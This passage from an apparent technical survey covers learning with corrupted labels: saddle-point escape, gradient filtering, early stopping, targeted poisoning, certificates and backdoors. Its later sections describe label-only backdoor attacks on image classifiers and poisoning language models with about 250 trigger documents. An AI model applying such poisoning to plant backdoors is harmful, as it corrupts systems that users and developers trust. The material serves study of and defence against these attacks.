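For fixed ε, the total number of examples needed is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. But the number needed for initialization grows as ε^(−3/2), so at ε = 1% this step alone takes about 1,000·d·log d examples. Das and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave open whether the method works for inputs that are merely sub-Gaussian. Their error rate is also larger than σ_noise·ε, the optimal order for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. For increasing activations, an earlier method nearly reaches this order, but without a bound on its running time. The result also covers only one weight vector, while the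 gated layers of a transformer combine several.

### Escaping saddle points

Some non-convex problems can be solved without a specially chosen starting point. A *second-order stationary point* is a point where the gradient is close to zero and the risk does not curve downwards significantly in any direction. This excludes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the risk falls in some direction. If every second-order stationary point is a good solution, finding any one of them is enough.

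Phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs is such a problem. With w* of length 1 and no noise, the risk is

F(w) = ½(3‖w‖⁴ − 2‖w‖² − 4(w·w*)² + 3).

The gradient of the risk is zero at w = ±w*, at w = 0, and at every w perpendicular to w* with ‖w‖² = 1/3. The risk is zero at w = ±w* and curves downwards in every direction at w = 0. At the perpendicular points, the risk is 4/3 and its curvature along w* is −4, so the learner can lower the risk by moving towards either w* or −w*. The only second-order stationary points are therefore the two correct solutions, ±w*.

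A guarantee of a small gradient, like Sever's, does not prevent a learner from stopping at the perpendicular points. The learner can escape them by also estimating the matrix of second derivatives robustly, as the Newton-type method mentioned earlier does. When the robust gradient estimate is close to zero, the learner looks for a direction in which the estimated curvature is clearly negative and steps along it. Corrupting a small share ε of the data changes the estimated curvature by order √ε, so the estimate of a curvature of −4 remains clearly negative. Near w*, the curvature is at least 4, so strong convexity limits the remaining error as before.

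The matrix has d² entries, so estimating it robustly with the filters described earlier takes about d²/ε examples instead of d/ε. With 1,000 weights and ε = 1%, that is 100 million examples instead of 100,000.

Phase retrieval is a special case of low-rank matrix sensing, in which a learner recovers an unknown low-rank matrix from linear measurements of its entries. The label (w*·x)² is a weighted sum of the entries of the rank-one matrix w*w*ᵀ, where the weights are the entries of xxᵀ. Under standard conditions on the measurements, the loss for higher-rank matrices has the same favourable landscape, so a robust search for second-order stationary points can recover them too.

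## Deep networks trained on corrupted labels

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. This is called *interpolation*, and it removes the high losses that many defences use to find wrong labels. A linear spam filter with few weights usually cannot fit ten flipped labels scattered among 1,000 emails, so those emails keep a high loss. A network that interpolates has near-zero loss on every example, so the losses do not show which labels are wrong.

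In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave every training photograph in CIFAR-10 a random class and trained standard image networks on them. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, while their test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of dimension d. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, and one of the networks they tested had 1.6 million.

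### Random errors and chosen errors

A network that can memorise wrong labels may still predict well. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and test accuracy stayed above 90%. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels on images of a 7, for example, are correct, compared with 9.9% for each wrong digit. The correct label is still the most common, and a network that in effect averages over many similar images can recover it. This takes a lot of data because the correct label is only one percentage point more common than each wrong one.

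Errors do more damage when they give a class the same wrong label than when they are random. If an adversary relabels just over half of the 7s as 1s, the most common label for a 7 is wrong, even though only about 5% of all labels have changed. Random relabelling would have to change 90% of all labels to have the same effect. Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured easily confused classes and still found high accuracy, but none of their tests let an adversary choose which examples to mislabel.

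If the network does interpolate, even random label errors usually affect its predictions on new inputs. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule fits every training label and gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If an ε share of the training labels is wrong at random, about an ε share of new inputs gets a wrong answer. An adversary can cause more errors by relabelling the examples that are closest to the most new inputs.

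Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions on the inputs, linear regression with many more weights than examples can fit random noise exactly with almost no increase in test error. They called this benign overfitting. According to *Deep lifts*, networks in experiments typically show "tempered" overfitting instead, where the noise raises test error by a limited amount that more data does not remove.

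### Filtering by the gradient at the output

Liu and colleagues propose a filter that is cheap enough for deep networks. It looks only at the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which training computes anyway. For each batch, the learner

1. computes the length of this output gradient for every example,
2. drops the share τ of the batch with the longest ones, and
3. takes an SGD step on the average gradient of the rest.

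Under the squared loss, dropping the examples with the largest output gradients is the same as dropping those with the highest losses. For classification with cross-entropy loss, the two rules can disagree. The output gradient is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the label is the first of three classes. The prediction (0.40, 0.60, 0) has a loss of 0.92 and an output gradient of length 0.85, while (0.35, 0.325, 0.325) has a higher loss, 1.05, but a shorter gradient, 0.80. Filtering by output gradient is therefore more likely than filtering by loss to drop examples where the network confidently predicts a class other than the label.

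**The bound.** Let C bound how strongly the outputs of the network respond to its weights, for every example. Let k be the length of the longest output gradient under the correct labels, and v the longest among the corrupted examples that the filter keeps. Liu and colleagues show that after dropping any ε share of a batch in which an ε share is corrupted, the average gradient is off by at most

Ck(3ε − 4ε²)/(1 − ε) + Cvε/(1 − ε).

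The filter controls v. If it keeps a corrupted example, it must have dropped a clean one with an output gradient at least as long, so v ≤ k. The bound then simplifies to 4Ckε. By the earlier result on SGD with biased gradients, training reaches weights where the clean gradient is also of order ε. (Liu and colleagues include a factor of the square root of the number of outputs.)

They present this as an improvement on Sever's √ε and attribute it to restricting the adversary to labels. Most of the improvement comes from a stronger assumption. If C and k are constants, no clean gradient can be longer than Ck, whereas Sever allows rare, long gradients. For linear models with inputs of bounded length, plain SGD already has a bias of order ε. The bound can also still depend on the dimension through C, which is about 32 in a linear model with 1,000 standard Gaussian inputs.

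In classification, the bound does not show that the filter is better than ordinary training. Changing a label changes p − y by a vector of length √2, so the bias of plain SGD is at most √2Cε. The filter's bound is smaller than this only if k is below about 0.35. But k also covers the corrupted examples, measured against their correct labels, so k can be small only if the network already gets those examples right.

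A network that has memorised every wrong label also satisfies a bound of this order. The gradient of its clean loss is zero on every uncorrupted training example and has norm at most √2C on each corrupted one, so the average gradient has norm at most √2Cε. Reaching an approximate stationary point of the clean training loss is therefore no evidence that the network was unaffected by the corruption.

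The theorem also assumes that every batch contains at most an ε share of corrupted examples, but the algorithm draws its batches at random, and many contain more. In regression, a single enormous false label left in such a batch can ruin the step.

The filter relies on the premise that relabelling is unlikely to change the direction of the average gradient. This premise fails for networks, as it did for the "invoice" emails, if the adversary relabels only examples whose gradients align.

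Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and 1,000 of them are too dark to make out, half of each animal. The network treats all dark photographs alike, so its output responds to the weights in nearly the same direction for each, with strength C. With correct labels, the 500 cats and 500 dogs pull in opposite directions and cancel. The adversary relabels the 500 dark dogs as cats, which is 1% of all labels. Under the logistic loss, the average gradient then shifts by

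500C/50,000 = 0.01C

in one direction. If the adversary had instead relabelled 500 photographs whose gradients were perpendicular to one another, the changes would have added up to only √500·C/50,000, or about 0.00045C, which is 22 times less.

The filter does not catch these errors. The network initially gives a dark photograph a 50% chance of being a cat, so the filter cannot distinguish relabelled cats from genuine ones. During training, the network learns that dark photographs are cats, and their output gradients shrink. The filter then drops clean photographs that the network classifies poorly. The bound of order ε still holds because its proof adds up the lengths of the changes regardless of direction, but flipping 1% of labels can shift the gradient here by as much as 0.01C, and an adversary who targets particular inputs can exploit this shift.

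On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues compared their filter with dropping the examples with the highest losses. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a nine-layer network. "Random" means wrong labels were spread over all other classes, and "paired" means each class had one fixed wrong label. In the last column, two networks select examples for each other by output gradient.

| Wrong labels | No filter | Highest losses dropped | Longest output gradients dropped | Two networks |
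|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% random | 44.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| 70% random | 24.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| 25% paired | 68.3 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| 45% paired | 48.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 73.8 |

The choice of filter matters little for random label errors but a lot for paired ones. Dropping the examples with the highest losses gives much lower accuracy with 45% paired errors than with 50% random errors, which fits the point about errors in a common direction.

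They also tested regression on CelebA, where the network predicts the coordinates of five facial landmarks. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. When 40% of the labels came from a wrong linear function of the inputs, R² was −32 with plain training, −2.5 with the Huber loss and 0.85 with the filter. These false labels are systematic, but the filter works because they are also large.

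The filter in these tests was given the true corruption fraction. Varying τ in the two-network version showed that dropping too few examples is usually worse than dropping too many. With 45% paired errors, accuracy was 65.1% when the learner dropped 35% of examples and 79.4% when it dropped 55%. With 70% random errors, however, dropping 80% lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%. One pass through the data took 55 seconds with the filter, 37 without it, and 146 with a version that computes each example's full gradient. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed types of corruption that did not adapt to the filter.

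### Stopping before the network fits the errors

A simpler defence is to stop training early, because networks often learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual exceptions. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) prove this for one kind of dataset in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

The training inputs form tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label. The adversary may change a limited fraction of the labels in each cluster. After a moderate number of gradient descent steps, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer then predicts the correct label for every training input, including those with corrupted labels. Fitting the wrong labels would require the weights to move much further from their initial values.

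While the weights are still close to their initial values, the network is almost linear in them, and gradient descent on the squared loss fits each pattern in the labels at its own speed. After t steps, it has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − αλ)^t of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. Inputs in a tight cluster have nearly the same gradient, so the cluster's average label has a large eigenvalue, while differences between labels within the cluster have small ones.

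Suppose a cluster contains 100 photographs whose correct label is +1, and the adversary has relabelled ten of them as −1. The average label is then 0.8. Suppose also that αλ is 0.1 for the average and 0.00001 for differences within the cluster. After 100 steps, the network has learned the average almost perfectly but only 0.1% of the differences, so it predicts about 0.8 for every photograph, including the ten with wrong labels. Its predictions for those ten turn negative only after about 59,000 steps, when it has learned 44% of the differences. If training stops anywhere between 100 and 50,000 steps, the network classifies all 100 photographs correctly.

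The limit on corruption within each cluster is essential. Suppose there are 100 clusters of equal size and the theorem tolerates 20% wrong labels in each. An adversary can change 20% of all labels without doing harm if the errors are spread evenly, but just over 0.2% of all labels is enough to exceed the limit in a single cluster. With just over 0.5%, the adversary can give most of that cluster the same wrong label, and the network trained with early stopping then predicts that label for the whole cluster. The guarantee against label-only corruption therefore holds only up to an ε that shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

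The learner also has to decide when to stop training, commonly by watching the error on held-out examples. This works when labels are flipped at random, because random flips preserve the ranking of models. But if the adversary has corrupted the held-out labels in the same way as the training labels, the network with the lowest held-out error may be one that has learned the corruption.

The theorem concerns gradient descent on the full dataset for networks with one hidden layer and weights near their initial values. The features of many deep networks change substantially during training, so the linear approximation does not describe these networks well.

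### Two-layer networks trained by SGD

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) prove a guarantee for networks trained by SGD on labels chosen by an adversary, in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width in the Presence of Adversarial Label Noise*. The network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units and fixed output weights, and each SGD step uses a fresh example. The correct rule is linear, although the network can represent far more complicated rules.

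A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let the network have m hidden units and compute

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j φ(w_j·x), with a_j = 1 or −1,

where the slope of φ lies between c and 1. Inputs have length at most 1, and a vector v of length 1 separates the classes with margin γ, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ whenever y is the correct label. Training uses the logistic loss and starts near zero. At step t, let p_t be the probability that the network gives to the opposite of the training label. SGD adds αp_t y∇f to the weights.

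- **Progress.** Compare the weights with a network u in which hidden unit j has weights a_j v/√m. On a correctly labelled example, y(u·∇f) is at least cγ, and on a corrupted one it is at least −1. If P is the sum of p_t over the correctly labelled examples, T steps increase the component of the weights along u by at least α(cγP − εT).
- **Length.** For leaky ReLU units, the inner product of the weights with ∇f equals f. One step therefore increases the squared length of the weights by 2αp_t yf + α²p_t²‖∇f‖², which is at most 0.56α + α², however large the network is.

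The component along u cannot exceed the total length, and hence

P/T ≤ ε/(cγ) + √((0.56/α + 1)/T)/(cγ).

The second term vanishes as training continues. Whenever the network misclassifies a correctly labelled example, p_t is at least ½. Averaged over a long run, its error on clean data is therefore at most about

2ε/(cγ) + ε.

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so extra capacity does not weaken it. For ε = 1% and c = 0.5, the bound is 9% if the margin is 0.5, and 41% if it is 0.1. Frei, Cao and Gu's result holds for any initial weights. For log-concave inputs with equal variance in all directions, which have no margin, their bound is of order √ε up to logarithms. Choosing γ = √ε gives this rate, since only about a fraction γ of inputs lies within γ of the boundary.

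Training uses each example only once, so the network cannot memorise any of them. The comparison is also with the best linear classifier, for which the sigmoid-type loss of Diakonikolas and colleagues achieves order ε. The theorem shows that a network can be nearly as robust as a linear model on a linear problem, but it gives no guarantee for problems that need a network.

In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) replace the linear rule with a weaker condition. They map each input to the features of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network at random initialization, and assume that the classes are linearly separable with margin γ in that feature space. This allows curved boundaries between the classes in the input space.

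In exchange, the guarantee covers much less corruption. The attack flips each label at random with a fixed probability β, which must fall roughly as 1/√n. Ignoring logarithms and the margin, this allows 245 flips in a dataset of 60,000, or 0.4%, but only 0.04% in a dataset of 6 million. The restriction comes from the logistic loss. As in the linear case, a flip adds the score z = y·f(x) to the loss, so random flips add βz on average. The theorem's target error is about 1/√n, which requires a fairly large z, so βz is small enough only if β is also about 1/√n. Wang and colleagues note that a learner who accepts slower convergence can tolerate more flips.

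The numbers are far from practical. Their label-flip theorem bounds the average error during training by

(ln²(√n/4) + ln(16n/δ))/(√n·γ²)

up to a constant, where δ is the probability of failure. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this falls below one half only at about 400 million examples. The required width is of order (ln(n/δ) + ln²n)/γ⁸, or about 40 billion hidden units. The authors also remark that β must be at most of order 1/m, which limits the width from above. Taken literally, with constants and other factors ignored, 40 billion units would allow less than one flipped label among the 400 million.

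Their experiments suggest that too much width does cause harm. They trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with width throughout on clean data, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell, whether the labels were flipped or the inputs altered. Whether very wide networks provably fail under such attacks is an open question.

### A random network that fits every label

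Early stopping and single-pass training avoid interpolation, but Madhow and Wang, in *Deep lifts*, study networks that fit every corrupted label. Their learner picks a network uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width W and depth D that have weights in a bounded range and match every training label up to a small tolerance. This procedure does not favor simple networks, so any success must come from the architecture.

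They assume that a much smaller network, of width w, computes the correct function, and that the adversary shifts an ε share of the labels by a bounded amount. Here "error" means the share of new inputs on which the prediction misses the correct value by more than the tolerance. With high probability, the error is at most of order

W(wD/n + ε),

times factors that depend on the depth of the small network and on logarithms of the other quantities.

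The proof compares the volume of weight space occupied by bad networks that fit the labels with the volume occupied by good networks that fit them. Bad networks rarely fit the clean labels by chance. For example, a network that is wrong on 5% of inputs matches 990 clean labels with probability 0.95⁹⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²². Good networks that fit every label, including the corrupted ones, are surprisingly common. One such network consists of the small correct network plus a few hidden units for each corrupted label, with all remaining units switched off. The added units produce a narrow spike at the corrupted input and leave the function unchanged elsewhere. The weights that lead out of a switched-off unit can take any value without changing the output, so this construction covers an enormous set of weights.

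The factor W comes from the spikes. Each active unit has about W outgoing weights, and almost all of them must stay close to zero to keep the switched-off units off. Memorising one label takes about four units, so it restricts about 4W weights. With εn corrupted labels, the penalty per training example is about 4Wε times a logarithmic factor.

For W = 1,000 and ε = 1%, Wε is 10, so the theorem gives no information, because an error probability cannot exceed 1. At that width, the bound is useful only if ε is well below 0.1%. Very narrow networks do not help much either. For constant ε, the precise form is W(1 + w/B)ε, where B is the number of corrupted labels that the network memorises per layer and W must exceed w + 4B + 4 for a single output. With w = 2, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the smallest permitted width is 11 and the expression equals 0.33, so a constant or logarithmic factor above three makes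 the bound uninformative.

The result also holds only at a chosen sample size, for a network whose depth grows in proportion to n. As n increases beyond that size with ε fixed, the error bound grows like log n.

Most importantly, the theorem does not cover SGD. It analyses a learner that nobody can run in practice and that Madhow and Wang call unrealistic. They extend the classification result to a distribution that still includes only networks that fit every label, but weights them in proportion to exp(−β′ × average cross-entropy loss). This distribution favours networks with lower loss and resembles the long-run behaviour of gradient descent with added noise. The error bound grows with β′/n and becomes vacuous when β′ is as large as n, the value that corresponds to Bayesian inference. No one has shown that ordinary SGD samples from either this distribution or the original one.

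The theorem establishes that a network can fit every wrong label without spoiling its predictions on other inputs. Some interpolating networks are wrong on nearly all new inputs, but when Wε is small enough, they make up a negligible share of the total.

### Memorised errors and perturbed inputs

Memorised label errors can make a network vulnerable to small changes in its inputs, even if they hardly affect ordinary test accuracy. The misclassified region around a wrongly labelled photograph contains few natural photographs, but many may lie close enough for an attacker to move them into it. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) measure this vulnerability by the adversarial risk, the probability that some point within distance ρ of a new input gets the wrong class.

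Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all possible inputs, and each training label is wrong with probability ε. If

n ≥ (8N/ε)·log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least ¼. The proof finds a set of balls that together contain a substantial share of the inputs and are each dense enough to receive many training examples. With enough examples, each of these balls contains a wrongly labelled one. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move every input in the ball to the memorised error.

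For N = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the condition requires about 8.5 million examples. With ρ = 0.2 and distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, covering all images of 784 pixels takes N = 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, balls. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate of the sample size is 10⁷⁸⁴. The theorem is more useful if part of the data is dense. If 10% of inputs lie in a single ball, about 30,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of 2.5%.

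Experiments show a much stronger effect than the theorem explains. Sanyal and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial error rose quickly with label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with only about 50,000 training images. A better proof for arbitrary classifiers cannot explain the difference. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal show that some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels and still has an adversarial risk close to zero when d is large. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2 × 10¹³ examples. Vulnerability at realistic sample sizes must therefore depend on which interpolating classifier training produces, or on the structure of the images.

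Random label errors harm test accuracy less than adversarially chosen ones, but Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform label noise causes almost as much adversarial risk as the most harmful choice of the same number of wrong labels, given slightly more data and a slightly larger ρ. Random errors already land in every dense region, so an adversary who wants a wrong label in each one gains little by choosing which labels to corrupt. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less harm than uniform noise at the same rate, plausibly because people mostly mislabel ambiguous images rather than typical ones.

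The lower bound applies only to classifiers that fit the wrong labels. Early stopping and filtering can avoid it by keeping the network from fitting those labels. However, a network can be vulnerable to perturbed inputs even when all its training labels are correct.

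## Errors aimed at chosen inputs, and certificates against them

Most of the bounds so far limit an average over inputs, but the harm from a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs depends on which inputs those are.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to decide which emergency patients need urgent treatment. One rare condition affects 1% of patients, always needs urgent treatment, and is easy to recognise from the records. In a training set of 100,000 records, the adversary changes the labels of all 1,000 patients with this condition from "urgent" to "can wait". A model that learns the corrupted labels perfectly classifies about 99% of future patients correctly, so its error is well within the 2ε limit, but it labels everyone with the condition "can wait". If the hospital tests the model on held-out records with the same corruption, it finds no errors.

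If a missed case of the condition has a loss of 1,000 and any other mistake has a loss of 1, the corrupted model's average loss is 10 per patient. A model that is wrong on a random 1% of patients has the same error rate, but its average loss is 0.11, about ninety times lower.

If a group makes up a share p of inputs and the average error is e, the error within the group can be as high as e/p, or 100% if p is at most e. A bound of 2ε on the average error therefore does not protect groups that make up less than 2ε of inputs. The hospital can test known groups separately on trusted labels, but the adversary may pick a group that nobody thought to test.

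### Corruption that depends on the test input

The hospital's adversary corrupts the data once, and the damage falls on one group. An adversary who knows which input the model will classify can do more. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved. They measure a learner by what we can call its targeted error, the probability, over a clean sample and a new input x, that some change to at most an ε share of the sample makes the learner wrong on x. The adversary may choose a different change for each x, so the inputs it can attack may add up to far more than an ε share.

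If some rule in the class fits all the clean data, the best possible targeted error is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension. Without targeting, the limit is 2ε for any d.

To see where d comes from, suppose 40 customers each send 0.5% of a company's email, or 20% in total. The class of rules is so rich that knowing the correct label for one customer doesn't help predict the labels for the others. With ε = 1%, the adversary can relabel all the email from any two customers.

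- If the adversary must corrupt the data before knowing which email comes next, a learner that trusts the labels is wrong on 1% of future mail.
- If the adversary knows the next email, it can relabel that sender's emails, so the same learner can be wrong on all 20%.
- A learner that ignores the labels and guesses is wrong on half of the 20%. No learner can do better than this 10%, because the adversary can make the sender's labels uninformative and the other labels do not help.

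Hanneke and colleagues prove their lower bound with a construction of this kind, using an adversary that changes only labels. Their upper bound also covers forged inputs, so forging inputs does not change the order of the targeted error.

Their method for reaching order dε splits the training data into about 7εn parts, trains a classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. At ε = 1%, each part has only about 14 examples. Each corrupted example lies in one part, so the adversary can spoil at most one part in seven. If the vote on x is wrong, at least half the votes are wrong, so at least 5/14 of the classifiers would have been wrong on x even without corruption. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, described earlier, has an expected error of at most 7εd when it trains on 1/(7ε) clean examples. By Markov's inequality, the vote is therefore wrong with probability at most

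7εd · 14/5 ≈ 20εd.

The published constant is 42, which comes from a looser count that also covers small samples. With this constant, the bound for a class with d = 1,000 falls below one half only if the adversary corrupts fewer than about 12 examples in a million. The published lower bound is εd/32, capped at 1%, so the constants differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hanneke and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

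### When no rule fits the clean data

Targeted corruption is harder to resist when even the best rule makes mistakes on clean data. Suppose exactly half of the emails that contain the word "offer" are spam, and nothing else distinguishes the spam from the rest, so the best possible error on these emails is 50%. If a learner predicts the majority label among such emails in the training data, an adversary who knows whether the next one is spam can change a few training labels to make the majority wrong. Doing this for each new email raises the error to nearly 100%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness, which can at least double its error.

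*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised learners avoid this doubling. For example, the learner could answer "spam" with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of spam labels rises from 40% to 60%. At ε = 1%, the adversary can move the share by one percentage point, which changes the probability by five points. The gradual rise adds at most 2.5 points to the error, because the learner sometimes gives the less likely answer. In a large sample, the learner's error is therefore at most 7.5 points above the best possible.

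A much better result is impossible. Any learner has to switch from "legitimate" to "spam" when the share of spam labels is around 50%. If it switches abruptly, a small corruption changes its answer, and if it switches slowly, it loses accuracy on clean data. The best compromise has an excess error of order √ε for a single input. With d separate inputs of equal frequency, the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on the one that matters and corrupt a fraction dε of that input's labels. The optimal excess error is therefore of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

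Chornomaz and colleagues reach this order by choosing a rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the rule's training error rises. They also prove that a learner can be designed to do just as well when the adversary sees its random numbers in advance.

### Certificates from a vote

A majority vote can also show how much corruption a particular prediction withstands. A *certificate* is a proof that a given prediction would not change under any corruption up to a stated amount. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) credit Levine and Feizi with a scheme that computes the certificate from the vote count.

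Suppose a company divides 100,000 emails among 500 spam filters, so each trains on 200. For a new email, 410 filters vote "spam" and 90 vote "legitimate". A corrupted training email affects only the filter that trained on it, so it changes at most one vote. After 159 changed votes, the count is 251 to 249 and the answer is still "spam". The prediction is therefore certified against up to 159 corrupted emails, or 0.159% of the data. This guarantee holds whether the adversary changed labels or forged whole emails, even if it aimed every change at this prediction.

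Even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against at most 249 corrupted emails. To withstand 1% corruption, the company would need more than 2,000 filters, each trained on fewer than 50 emails. In general, each part must contain fewer than 1/(2ε) examples, so a larger dataset allows more filters without raising this limit. The scheme therefore suits tasks that a model can learn from little data, or values of ε far below 1%.

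Training takes a moderate amount of computation, since each example goes to only one model. Prediction takes more because every input must pass through all 500 filters.

### Certifying that the answer is correct

A certificate from a vote shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Similarly, all 500 filters may give the same wrong answer because none of them was trained on enough emails of a rare type.

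Balcan and colleagues instead certify that the answer is correct, assuming the correct rule belongs to the class. For a new email, the learner uses the possibly corrupted training data to compute the lowest training error of any rule in the class that classifies the email as spam, say 0.4%, and the lowest of any that classifies it as legitimate, say 1.7%. If the adversary changed less than 1.7% of the data, the correct rule has a training error below 1.7%, so it must classify the email as spam.

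The learner can find each number by adding enough copies of the new email with the desired label to force the rule to fit it, then running ERM once. When the two numbers are equal, the learner declines to certify an answer. An adversary within the budget can therefore cause more refusals but never a certified mistake.

This method certifies as many inputs as any method can. For a budget ε, it certifies x whatever the adversary does if every rule that differs from the correct rule on at most 2ε of the training inputs agrees with the correct rule about x. If any such rule disagrees, no learner can certify x, by the two-target argument.

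For linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the share of inputs without a certificate is at most

π√d(2ε + τ),

where τ is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With ε = 1% and τ = 0.1%, this is 20% for d = 9 and 66% for d = 100, and the bound says nothing once d reaches 230. An average error of 2ε would be 2% in all three cases, so protection for individual inputs costs much more in high dimensions.

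ERM is intractable for linear classifiers in general, but Balcan and colleagues avoid it when the inputs are log-concave and the adversary is limited to malicious noise. They start from the localised algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, which returns weights at an angle of order ε to the correct ones. For an input of typical length √d, the computed score therefore differs from the correct one by at most order ε√d. If the computed score is larger than that in absolute value, its sign must be right. The learner can certify all such inputs in polynomial time, leaving a fraction of order ε√d uncertified, up to logarithmic factors.

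The assumption about the class excludes large neural networks. A network that can fit any labels reaches zero training error whichever answer it gives to the new input, so both numbers are zero and the learner never certifies anything.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an adversary who changes only training labels. They compute the fewest labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit the whole altered training set and also give a chosen test input the adversary's preferred answer. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough for one image of a 0 to be classified as a 4.

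After two labels are changed, a classifier that answers 4 can fit the data, but the learner doesn't have to choose it, since another classifier may fit the same labels and still answer 0. A learner that accepts some training errors may go wrong after fewer changes. For ERM, half as many can be enough, for the same reason that its error is 2ε rather than ε.

Finding the exact number of labels that must change is NP-complete. Gupta and colleagues therefore split the data into small blocks, solve each block exactly as an integer programme, and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset also works within each block. A separate training procedure gives an upper bound. On 15 public datasets, the average share of labels that had to change was as low as 3%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people could also use the method to contest a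 decision, by checking whether the few labels the decision depends on are right.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

In a *backdoor* attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a faint pattern over a photograph. Images with the trigger do not occur in the clean distribution, so a bound on the population risk does not limit the model's error on them.

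Attackers usually put the trigger into some training images, but changing labels is enough. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) reports a 99.4% success rate on triggered test images after corrupting 2% of CIFAR-10 labels and leaving every training image untouched. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%, so testing on those images would not reveal the attack.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 3% of labels corrupted. They measured 99.7% success, and the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. With a different trigger, they measured 32.4% success where the original work had reported 99.9%, so the attack is more reliable in some forms than in others.

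They then tested defences that look for suspicious labels, delete those examples and retrain. Many such defences examine the internal features of a network trained on the corrupted labels. By then, the network has adapted its features to the errors, much as a network that interpolates has no high losses left to detect. Dey and Islam kept the test the same and changed only the features. The test compares each photograph's label with those of its nearest neighbours. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random corrupted example as more suspicious than a random clean one. For dogs relabelled mostly as cats, the results were

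- 0.546 with features from the network trained on corrupted labels, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss,
- 0.967 with features from a public image model that had never seen the labels,
- 0.995 with features from a network trained on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

On another pair of classes, a defence that the attack's inventors recommend reduced the success rate to about 1% but deleted 20% of every class. Comparing examples with class averages, using the public model's features, deleted only 6% and gave higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. On three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack's success remained.

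A higher detection score did not always mean better protection. On the dog and cat pair, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often under a competing method, which had the higher detection score on two of the four pairs. The defence that worked best against the fixed attack was also the first to fail when the attacker knew about it. These results come from one dataset and one network design, but they suggest judging a defence by how the retrained model performs.

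No voting certificate would help here. Three per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,500 labels, so a defender would need more than 3,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 17 photographs.

### How many poisoned documents affect a language model

For language models, the share of corrupted data can be a poor measure of danger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents and at none with 100. Because the larger models were trained on more text, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

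The larger dataset was not safer, although we would expect it to be if we measured corruption only by the fraction ε. A plausible reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so additional clean documents do not contradict the poisoned ones. All the text containing the trigger is corrupted, even though it is a tiny share of the whole dataset. The same is true of the earlier spam example, where the adversary marks every message containing a rare word as spam.

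In a second set of experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In fine-tuning, the later stage of training on examples of desired behaviour, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Later studies of fine-tuning support this only in part.

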